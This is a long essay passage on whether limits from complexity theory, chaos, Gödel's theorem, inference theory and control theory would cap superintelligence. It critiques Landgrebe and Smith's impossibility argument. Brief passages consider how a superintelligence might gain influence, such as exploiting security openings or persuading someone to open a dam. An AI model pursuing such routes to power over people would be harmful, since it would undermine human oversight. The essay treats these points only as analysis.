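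The traveling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is much easier if an approximate answer is good enough. On any ordinary map, a simple method guarantees a tour at most twice as long as the shortest one. It starts with the shortest network of roads that links all the cities, which a computer can find quickly. This network can't be longer than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour leaves a network that still links every city. Driving all the way around the network uses each road twice, so the trip is at most twice as long as the best tour. Skipping cities already visited never makes the trip longer and usually shortens it.

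Practical methods do far better. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. The number of possible tours has more than 11 million digits. The researchers knew how close they were without knowing the shortest tour, because they had calculated a length that no tour can beat. A crude version of this calculation adds the two shortest links at each city and halves the total, since every tour uses two links at every city. For some maps, programs find the shortest tour. The largest such map that Gwern mentions has 85,900 cities.

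Some very large satisfiability problems have also been solved quickly. One program took 14.5 seconds to find a plan for a satellite-scheduling problem with nearly 20 million true-or-false statements and about 70 million rules, not counting the time needed to translate the problem into that form. Trying every combination would be infeasible, but real scheduling problems have a great deal of structure that the program can use.

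A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The technologist Ramez Naam, a skeptic of superintelligence, cited protein folding as a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. In simplified models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard. Yet in 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It had learned from the known structures of other proteins and didn't search through all the possible shapes.

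Aaronson had explained years earlier why natural proteins might be an easy case. A protein that folded unpredictably could harm the organism that relied on it, so evolution probably favored proteins that fold reliably, with exceptions such as the misfolded proteins called prions. He saw no reason to expect that a protein designed to encode a hard satisfiability problem would fold quickly or reliably. AlphaFold's success does not suggest that a computer could predict how such a protein would fold.

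Some hard problems are also hard to approximate. Computer scientists have proved that finding even a very rough approximation of the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, even a superintelligence would have no polynomial-time algorithm that does this for every graph.

### What a small advantage is worth

Naam's argument was mainly against a sudden leap from human-level AI to something godlike. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 percent of the AI's own level, so progress would stall.

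Gwern finds this hard to make sense of, because the AI could copy itself and get a mind with 100 percent of its intelligence. He suspects that Naam is assuming a fixed amount of computing for each improvement, in which case the AI could continue by using more computers. None of this shows that an AI could improve itself quickly, and steeply rising difficulty would be a good reason to expect it to slow down.

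A small advantage on each decision can also add up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, compared with a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

Ignoring draws, it would win 94 percent of single games and about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Chess and Go, when generalized to larger boards, are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, but computers still beat the best human players at both games.

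On some tasks, the skeptics are right that extra intelligence would gain little. No superintelligence could shorten the 1,904,711-city tour by more than 0.0474 percent. Gwern notes that saving the last one or two percent can still be valuable to a shipping company, whose profit margin may be only a few percent of its revenue. But that is a modest result for a mind far beyond the human level. The remaining room for improvement varies from task to task, and complexity theory alone can't show how much there is.

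### Problems that stay hard for everyone

Cryptography depends on problems that even a superintelligence could not solve quickly. A cipher has to be secure for nearly every key, so cryptographers look for problems that are hard on average. NP-hardness isn't enough, because an NP-hard problem may be hard only in rare cases. Cryptographers have no proof that any problem is hard on average, and large quantum computers would break some of the ciphers in use, including those that depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. But if a cipher has no hidden weakness and its key is long enough, an AI that intercepted a message could not decipher it by calculation, however intelligent it was.

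A superintelligence that could not break a cipher might still get the message another way. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail to plant bugs in them, tapped cables between data centers, stole keys, and exploited flaws in software. Gwern lists these methods and thinks the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. A superintelligence would probably be better than people at finding such openings.

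Exact simulation of matter is another problem that more intelligence may not solve. An ordinary computer needs up to 2^n numbers to describe n quantum particles that can each be in two states, or about 10^30 for 100 particles. Naam observed that computational chemistry was still hard even though computing power per dollar had increased trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s. Chemists get useful results from approximations, and quantum computers may eventually simulate some molecules that ordinary ones can't. A superintelligent chemist would face the same exponential growth and would have to rely on better approximations, better machines or experiments.

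## The claim that human intelligence cannot be computed

The limits discussed so far apply to brains as much as to computers, so none of them could stop a machine from matching a person. A law against human-level AI would have to involve something that people can do and computers can't. No computer can solve certain problems, however much time and memory it has, and some philosophers and scientists believe that human thought is beyond computers in a similar way.

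### The halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. It takes the text of any program and an input for it, always answers "stops" or "runs forever", and is always right. Anyone could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does two things:

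1. It uses H to find out whether p would stop if p received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is "stops", D loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H answers that D will stop, and it stops if H answers that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Legg's unpredictable sequence is built the same way, with each bit the opposite of the prediction.

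H would have been useful for settling open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers in order and stop at the first one that is not such a sum. The program stops only if the conjecture is false, so H would settle the conjecture by determining whether the program stops.

Turing's theorem rules out only a method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A program that prints one word and ends will stop, and software tools can prove the same of much larger programs. As far as anyone knows, people can't decide every case either. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and a short program could search for a counterexample and stop if it found one. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for more than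 250 years without finding out whether that program would stop. The halting problem therefore separates people from machines only if people have some way around it.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds can do something no computer can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in 1989. Both relied on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply mechanically. A system is consistent if it never proves two statements that contradict each other.

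For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F could prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. But F is consistent, so it cannot prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true.

Lucas and Penrose apply this to the mind roughly as follows:

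1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind works like a computer. Some formal system F then proves exactly what the mathematician could ever prove.
2. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that F's sentence G is true.
3. F can't prove G, so the mathematician can do something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon (2024) doubts that people can recognize the truth of G for every consistent system. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To do better than F, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Nobody knows how to establish consistency for a system that captures everything a human mind can prove, and experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. In 1902, when the second volume of Gottlob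 Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was already at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

Human mathematicians may sometimes believe contradictory things. If so, the system that matches them is inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. An AI doesn't have to be consistent either. Turing pointed out in 1947 that such theorems limit the intelligence only of machines that never make mistakes.

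People also have sentences like G. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This limit doesn't make him less intelligent than his readers.

Penrose rejects the common view that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process. He suspects that the brain uses quantum effects that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, engineers might still build a machine that uses the same effects, so his theory would rule out digital computers but not every design. Simon adds that the abilities people need to get by in a changing world might all be computable even if the ability to recognize Gödel sentences is not.

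### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can describe the brain mathematically well enough to reproduce its abilities on a computer. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they consider the impossibility of human-level AI "analogous to the thesis that it is impossible to create a perpetual motion machine". The book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT.

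In simplified form, their argument has five premises:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least about as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build such technology is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning roughly the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
3. To emulate a system's behavior, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
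5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

If human intelligence cannot be computed, human-level AI is impossible, and so is superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith go further and say that no machine will ever have the general cognitive abilities of a crow. They distinguish what is impossible with today's technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what is impossible for mathematical reasons, such as solving the halting problem. They mainly claim the mathematical kind of impossibility.

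Complex systems, as they use the term, have seven properties:

| Property | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution | Elements of the system appear, disappear and change in kind, as when a language gains new words |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different elements interact in different ways, like the proteins in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act at the same time |
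| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states don't reveal how it will behave over time |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context-dependence | The system's behavior, and even its boundary, change with its surroundings |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later |

They contrast these with "logic systems", whose behavior engineers can predict from equations and rules. They put all machines, including neural networks, in that category. In a 2024 reply to their critics, they wrote that any one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex.

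### Predicting a system and producing one like it

At least one of these properties, chaos, can be produced on a computer with one line of code. The code starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376. Starting from 0.300001 gives almost the same numbers at first, but within about 20 steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. This sensitivity makes it hopeless to predict the sequence far ahead from a rough measurement of its starting point, but a computer can easily generate a sequence like it.

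Simon makes a similar point with cellular automata, programs in which cells on a grid change according to simple rules. Often nobody can predict the results without running the program. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a program's output can resemble a complex system's in some respects, but that the program is still a logic system. They may be right about that, but an AI only has to produce the right output.

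Similarly, forecasters can't say days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Simon accepts for the sake of argument that brains are like this, and that nobody could therefore build a replica of a particular person that would always make the same choices. But human-level AI doesn't have to replicate anyone. He compares it to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler that musicians made music with even though it couldn't reproduce the subtle timing of human drummers.

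### Does AI need a model of the brain?

The second premise is doubtful for a similar reason. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different steps. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. Landgrebe and Smith agree that DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but they don't call it intelligent, because it can't solve new kinds of problems.

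Rapaport also objects that they demand a perfect model of the brain, when an imperfect one might be enough. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, and the book's definition supports them, since it counts a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. But this makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because they must show that every possible approximation would fall short.

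The lack of an exact solution doesn't show that human intelligence can't be computed. No general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies under gravity, yet, as Simon notes, NASA hit a 160-meter-wide asteroid 7 million miles from Earth with a spacecraft traveling at 14,000 miles per hour. Brains are far less regular than orbits, and Landgrebe and Smith emphasize turbulence, which physicists can't model exactly. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with cognition, they answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of it and that the brain's electrical activity has similar features. For this to support their claim, they would have to show that thinking depends on the details of the turbulence and not just on the oxygen the blood delivers.

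The book does contain a short deductive argument for the fourth premise. Every computable model consists of simple logical operations, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that it can only model a logic system. Simon answers that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. A computer calculating the path of a storm follows orderly rules, but it still represents a storm. He agrees that some questions about dynamical systems are provably uncomputable, but it isn't clear that anyone would need to answer them to build a useful model.

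People get by in a complex world with rules of thumb rather than accurate models. Nobody can predict whether it will be raining on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so, as Simon puts it, people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. An AI could use rules of thumb too.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that people can create intelligence without mathematics, by having children. They think engineers need a mathematical model because their machines have to meet requirements. But engineers who train a neural network specify its structure and the training method, and training determines what it learns. They don't need a theory of how people recognize faces to train a network to recognize them. Landgrebe and Smith object that training works only with representative examples, which a complex system can't supply. Their main example of such a system is conversation.

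### Conversation as a test

Language is a good test of their theory because, according to Rapaport, they consider mastering it both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. They argue that a remark's meaning depends on the situation, what the speakers know, and what each of them wants at that moment. These keep changing, so there is no stable distribution of conversations from which to draw training data. They add that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. If each remark allows 1,000 sensible replies, four replies in a row give a trillion possibilities.

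The number of possibilities doesn't matter much if a learner can generalize. There are about 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a child who has practiced a few hundred sums can add any of them. The claim about changing distributions is more serious, because a model can fail on inputs unlike its training data. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens in conversation.

The book predicted that machines would make mistakes such as answering a cry for help with a routine question, or failing to understand a pun. Around the same time, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that chatbots still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight, and that machines would never be able to respond spontaneously, as people do, over a longer conversation.

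In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a humanlike character, the judges picked it as the person 73 percent of the time. They picked it much less often when it didn't have those instructions. The experiment was a version of the test that Turing proposed in 1950. Rapaport (2026) describes a three-way disagreement about such results in *Has AI Succeeded?*. Some people think that language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of thinking, others that they have passed it without being intelligent, and still others that they haven't passed it.

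By 2026 many people were having conversations much longer than five minutes with language models, which can usually explain a pun. These models still make mistakes that no person would make, so they don't prove that human-level AI is possible. But they are evidence against the argument that a machine can't learn to hold a conversation from recorded language.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT had changed nothing and that they didn't expect anything to change later. The publisher of the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) says the core argument remains the same. Landgrebe and Smith say that a language model only computes a likely continuation of a text and doesn't understand any of it. They think it can't take part in a real conversation, at least not one that meets a person's more demanding psychological needs.

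It is fair to ask whether language models understand anything, but that is a separate question from what they can do. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of human-level AI includes any AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. A machine that did this would refute their conclusion, whether or not it understood what it was doing.

They similarly argued that traffic in downtown San Francisco is too unpredictable for engineers to collect adequate training data for a self-driving car. Since 2024 anyone in the city has been able to hail a Waymo car with no driver. The cars sometimes need help from remote staff, and they don't have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which the book requires. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that reliability either, and that a self-driving car only has to be as safe as they are.

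### How far the comparison with perpetual motion holds

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection that mathematicians may find new ways to model complex systems. They answer that this would take a bigger discovery than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and would mean that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg were wrong to conclude that no such advance is possible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

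Rapaport also notes that the book often qualifies its claims. It says, for example, that nobody can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable has no such qualification. It covers every program anyone could write, because assuming that a solution exists leads to a contradiction. He finds no comparable proof in the book, only evidence that current methods fail. The Paris Academy likewise had no proof of impossibility when it stopped reading papers on squaring the circle.

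Measurements such as Joule's also supported the energy laws, but no similar measurement supports the claim that nobody can model a complex system well enough to match its abilities. Anyone who expects human-level AI already rejects either that claim or the claim that AI requires a model of the brain. The argument therefore fails the first exclusion condition, which requires independent support.

Even specialists in complex systems don't clearly support the claim, whereas physics textbooks clearly state that energy is conserved. Rapaport points out that the textbook on which Landgrebe and Smith rely describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the textbook means algorithms that run in nature, whose rules people can't work out, rather than algorithms that run on computers.

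## Limits on what any agent can predict or control

Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict a complex system in every detail. This matters especially for goal-directed AI, which has to predict at least roughly what its actions will do. Physicists, mathematicians and engineers have proved several limits on prediction and control, and most apply regardless of how the agent works.

### Laplace's predictor and chaos

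In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle at one moment. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, it would know the future as well as the past. Unlike this unlimited intellect, a finite one would have to measure the particles, and every measurement has some error.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is

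δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, such as the width of a storm. Solving for the time this takes gives the forecasting horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The horizon depends on the logarithm of the precision, so better measurements extend it only slowly. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, and adding the same amount again requires another 1,000-fold improvement. In the chaotic sequences made with 4x(1 − x), errors double at each step on average, so starting points a millionth apart stayed close for almost 20 steps.

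In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculated this limit for a simplified pinball machine in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R, separated by gaps of length L.

1. Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. The two paths hit the disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R.
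2. Bouncing doubles this angle, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

With disks 2 centimeters in radius and gaps of 5 centimeters between them, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The table shows how many bounces the error takes to reach 2 centimeters, at which point the ball might miss the next disk entirely.

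| Initial uncertainty about the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom (10^-10 meters) | 11.9 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom. He attributes this limit on precision to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. It would allow the position of an 80-gram steel ball to be definite to about 10^-17 meters, although heat and the roughness of the metal would cause larger errors. This correction makes little difference to Heninger's conclusion, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

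A person and a superintelligence using the same instruments face the same limit. Heninger thinks a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but only by designing better cameras or machining the parts more precisely. Thinking harder about the ball's path would not help, because the rules are simple geometry.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted, about two weeks. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely would add about 20 days. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the gain is smaller, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each further improvement in detail therefore adds less time than the one before. If each adds half as much as the last,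 all possible improvements together add only a finite amount of time. The two-week figure is an estimate rather than a theorem, and it applies to the weather on a particular day. Seasonal differences, such as Chicago being warmer in July than in January, can be predicted further ahead.

### Why no predictor can know everything

Even in a universe without chaos, Laplace's predictor would fail because it is part of the universe it is predicting. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) turns this argument into a theorem.

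Wolpert defines an inference device as any physical system that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the universe. The definition covers computers that predict the future, instruments that observe the present and records of the past. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

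For every device, there is a question it can't be sure of answering correctly. Suppose a computer in a perfectly predictable universe will display "yes" or "no" at noon, and the question is whether the universe at one o'clock will be in a state that can follow only from a "no" at noon. If the computer displays "yes", the universe will be in a state that can follow from a "yes", so the answer is wrong. If it displays "no", the universe will be in a state that can follow only from a "no", so the answer is wrong again. More computing time doesn't help, and neither does loading the correct answer into the program, because whichever answer the computer displays makes the opposite one true. Turing used the same trick to prove that no program can solve the halting problem.

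A second device could answer this question by watching the first one's display. But Wolpert proved that two devices can't each infer the other's answer if they are independent. Two devices are independent if any setting of one is compatible with any setting of the other.

Suppose that devices A and B could infer each other. A could then be set to answer "Does B display yes?" correctly, which would make its answer match B's. B could be set to answer "Does A display no?" correctly, which would make its answer differ from A's. Since the devices are independent, someone could choose both settings at once. The two answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

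Wolpert also defines a stronger power that lets one device work out what another would answer under any setup. No two devices can have this power over each other, even if they are not independent. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), such limits would hold even in a universe where agents could send signals faster than light or solve problems that no ordinary computer can.

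These theorems cover every design and rule out Laplace's predictor, but they prevent very little that anyone would want an AI to do. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular facts and not about every function of the universe. A prediction can also account for its own effects. For instance, a navigation app can allow for the traffic its advice will cause. The theorems forbid two independent agents from predicting each other perfectly, but they allow one to predict the other, so they don't protect people from a superintelligence that understands them better than they understand it.

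### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even an agent with perfect foresight needs enough different actions to deal with what it foresees. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby stated this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. If an agent faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, the number of different outcomes is at least D/R. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

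Suppose a dial with six positions starts at zero, and something turns it forward by zero to five notches. A regulator sees how far it has moved, but can only leave it alone or turn it back three notches. The regulator can always bring the dial to one of the first three positions, but with two responses to six possible turns, it can't narrow the result to fewer than 6/2 = 3 positions. To return the dial to zero every time, it needs six different responses.

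The law assumes that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Many useful actions break this assumption. A roof keeps out rain from any direction, so a family doesn't need a separate response to each storm. If the regulator could reset the dial to zero from any position, it would need only one response.

A superintelligence would need a large enough set of actions, as any human manager does. An AI that could only send text messages couldn't stop a flood directly, however well it understood rivers, but it might persuade somebody to open a dam. Because the law doesn't limit how many responses an agent can acquire, it doesn't limit how capable the agent can become.

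### How much control a bit of information gives

A regulator also has to know which response to choose. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd derived a limit on how far information can improve control. They measured control by how much an agent reduces a system's entropy, the average uncertainty about its state, in bits. An agent that holds a system in one known state has reduced the system's entropy to zero.

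Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and an agent may leave it or turn it over. If the agent can't see the coin, heads and tails remain equally likely whatever it does. If it looks first, it can turn the coin over whenever it shows tails, so the coin always ends up heads. The agent has then gained one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy from the coin.

The witness who is right 90 percent of the time would give the agent only 0.53 bits. If the agent turns the coin over whenever the witness says "tails", the coin ends up heads 90 percent of the time. Its entropy falls from one bit to about 0.47, so the entropy removed again equals the information gained.

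The general rule is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

Here ΔH is the entropy that the agent removes, ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any agent could remove without observing the system, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the agent's choice of action C. If the agent could place the coin heads up, ΔH_blind would be one bit and the agent would not need to look. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* makes the same distinction with noise. Earplugs reduce noise without detecting it, while noise-canceling headphones must detect the incoming sound to produce a wave that cancels it.

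*Proof Explained* gives a simple proof. On the occasions when the agent chooses a particular action, it behaves like a blind agent that always chooses that action, so on average it can't remove more entropy than the best blind agent could. Any extra reduction must come from what the agent knew about the system when it chose, which the mutual information measures.

The rule gives the maximum value of information, and an agent may get less. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a random string of five bits. If a player guesses the string, the computer changes it to 00000. Otherwise, the string stays the same. A player who sees the first four bits and guesses the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind player can remove at most one bit, whatever the starting distribution. The rule therefore allows a player with four bits of information to remove up to five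 bits, but this player removes only 2.17.

The rule holds for human and artificial controllers, but it covers only a single round of observing and acting. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves memory, learning and adaptation for later work. The rule also measures only how predictable the final state is, not how much anyone wants it, so always turning the coin to tails would count as much as always turning it to heads.

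### Wentworth's password

In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth conjectured that a similar rule limits how well an agent can achieve its goals, with n more bits of observation allowing at most n more bits of optimization. To measure optimization, he imagined giving the agent a random goal and counting the bits someone could learn about that goal from the result. In the coin example, an agent that can't see the coin can't carry out an instruction to make it heads or tails. Seeing it lets the agent do so, and the result then reveals one bit about the instruction.

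Wentworth later found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a commenter. Suppose a system accepts a million-bit message, but only with the right 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of success, so on average it transmits about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password transmits the full million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add a million bits of optimization, so the conjecture is false.

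This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's rule. In their formula, ΔH_blind is the best a blind agent could do from any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind agent that happened to use that password could overwrite a million random bits. ΔH_blind is therefore about a million bits, and the rule permits everything the agent with the password does.

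Wentworth then asked what the true limit is. His example suggested that each observed bit might at most roughly double the optimization, but he did not prove this. A skeptic therefore can't calculate a superintelligence's maximum influence by counting the bits it has observed. A few bits can give it a lot of influence if they encode a password, a bank account number or the location of a rare ore deposit. But the agent still has to get those bits from somewhere. It can't work out a random password by thinking, although it can try guesses.

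### Bode's integral

Feedback control has a limit that looks much more like the conservation of energy. In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a result about systems that measure their own output and correct it, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. For a disturbance that repeats at frequency ω, let S(ω) be the size of its effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If S is 0.1, feedback has removed 90 percent of the disturbance. If S is 2, feedback has made the disturbance twice as bad. Bode's integral is

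∫ ln S(ω) dω = π (p₁ + p₂ + …)

The integral runs over all frequencies from zero upward. Each p is the rate at which some deviation would grow if nobody controlled the system. If the system is stable without control, there are no such rates and the integral is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies must come with an increase at others.

The reason is that a correction always arrives slightly late. It still opposes a disturbance that changes slowly, but a fast-changing disturbance may have reversed direction by then, in which case the correction adds to it.

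Some noise-canceling headphones use feedback from a microphone inside each ear cup. Suppose they reduce noise below 500 hertz to a tenth of its original level. That contributes 500 × ln(0.1), or about −1,150, to the total. If the feedback has no effect above 5,500 hertz, the 5,000 hertz in between must contribute +1,150, so noise there has to be about 26 percent stronger on average. If the feedback stops at 2,500 hertz, the increase has to be about 78 percent. A designer can choose to put the extra noise at frequencies where there was little to begin with, but can't eliminate it.

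Bode's equation holds only if the controlled system and the controller are both linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and if their behavior does not change over time. The feedback must also keep the system stable, and at high frequencies its strength must fall at least as fast as 1/ω², as it does in most real equipment.

Bode's original result applies only to linear systems that don't change over time, so it usually doesn't cover an AI that learns while it controls something. But researchers have used information theory to derive similar limits without those restrictions. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), these limits hold for any controller that keeps the system stable and doesn't respond to events before they happen, including controllers based on deep learning.

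Unstable systems make the total unavoidable amplification larger. The tilt of a broom balanced on a fingertip grows at a rate of about 3.5 per second. For a pencil the rate is about 8.8, so the unavoidable amplification is two and a half times as large. The controller also needs information faster, at least 5 bits per second for the broom and nearly 13 for the pencil. Most people can balance a broom but not a pencil. In 2009 researchers in Zurich built a robot that balanced a pencil on its tip by watching it with very fast cameras. The robot faced the same limits as a person, but it could detect and correct the tilt sooner.

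Of the limits in this section, Bode's integral is the closest to a conservation law. It is proven, engineers rely on it, and its later versions cover almost every design. It rules out a feedback controller that reduces disturbances at every frequency. Superintelligence doesn't require such a controller, so the law doesn't meet the fourth exclusion condition.

### What thought alone cannot supply

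Together, these results support a serious objection to some claims about superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power will be practically unbounded. They consider a system with arbitrarily great cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Superintelligence requires far less ability than this, but any limit on such a system, including the limit from chaos, also applies to weaker systems.

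Much of the power people attribute to superintelligence depends on data it would have to collect. Suppose a drug cures about half of the patients who take it. Measuring its cure rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, requires about 9,600 patients. With 100 patients, the margin of error is about ten points, and no analysis of those 100 results alone can reduce it much. An AI that understood the disease might predict the cure rate from other evidence, but someone would have had to collect that evidence too.

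Learning theory has similar minimums. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* describes a theorem that no method is guaranteed to learn every rule in a large family from fewer than a certain number of examples. Neural networks often need far fewer examples than such worst-case results suggest, because real data have more structure. The same note covers computational irreducibility, the idea that for some systems no method of prediction is faster than simulating every step. Mathematicians have rarely proved that a real system has this property.

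Eliezer Yudkowsky once wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. He meant that it would consider the theory, not necessarily believe it. Near the Earth's surface, the theory's predictions differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A clever mind might invent both theories from very little data, but it would need better instruments, or observations of something other than an apple, to find out which is correct.

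Opponents can also deny an agent the information it needs. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses each move by rolling a die will do as well on average as any opponent, even a superintelligent one.

The objection is strongest against the scenario where an AI thinks in isolation for a few days and produces a complete plan for transforming the world. If the plan depends on how untested drugs affect patients or how a particular government will react, the AI will need experiments or observations that may take months. But like Zenil's point that AI needs contact with the real world, this is a reason to expect slower progress rather than a ceiling on ability.

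### Steering what nobody can predict

An agent can often control a system without predicting it. Suppose a pinball player could see the ball after every bounce and give it a small push. Each bounce makes an error in the ball's position about five times as large, so to keep the ball within a millimeter of a chosen path, the player would have to measure its position to within a fifth of a millimeter each time. That takes about 2.3 bits of information per bounce. With a good camera and frequent corrections, the player could keep the ball on course indefinitely, whereas a player who could only launch it would lose track of it within 12 bounces, even with atomic precision.

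In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a chaotic system with small adjustments. The controller waits until the system comes close to the desired state by itself, then nudges it repeatedly to keep it there. Touchette and Lloyd calculated the minimum information this requires. If errors double at each step, the controller needs at least one bit per step. In their simulations, the method needed more than the minimum.

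Chaos can even reduce the effort needed for control, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA engineers redirected a spacecraft already in space toward a comet, which it reached in 1985. They needed only the small amount of fuel it had left, because its path through the combined gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun was sensitive to small pushes.

Another option is to make the system simpler. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it. They score most of their points in the parts of the machine where the ball is predictable. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way, since only a fool gets into situations that require genius. A farmer who can't forecast a drought can dig a well. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not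 omniscience*, another commenter argued that a capable AI would likewise look for plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

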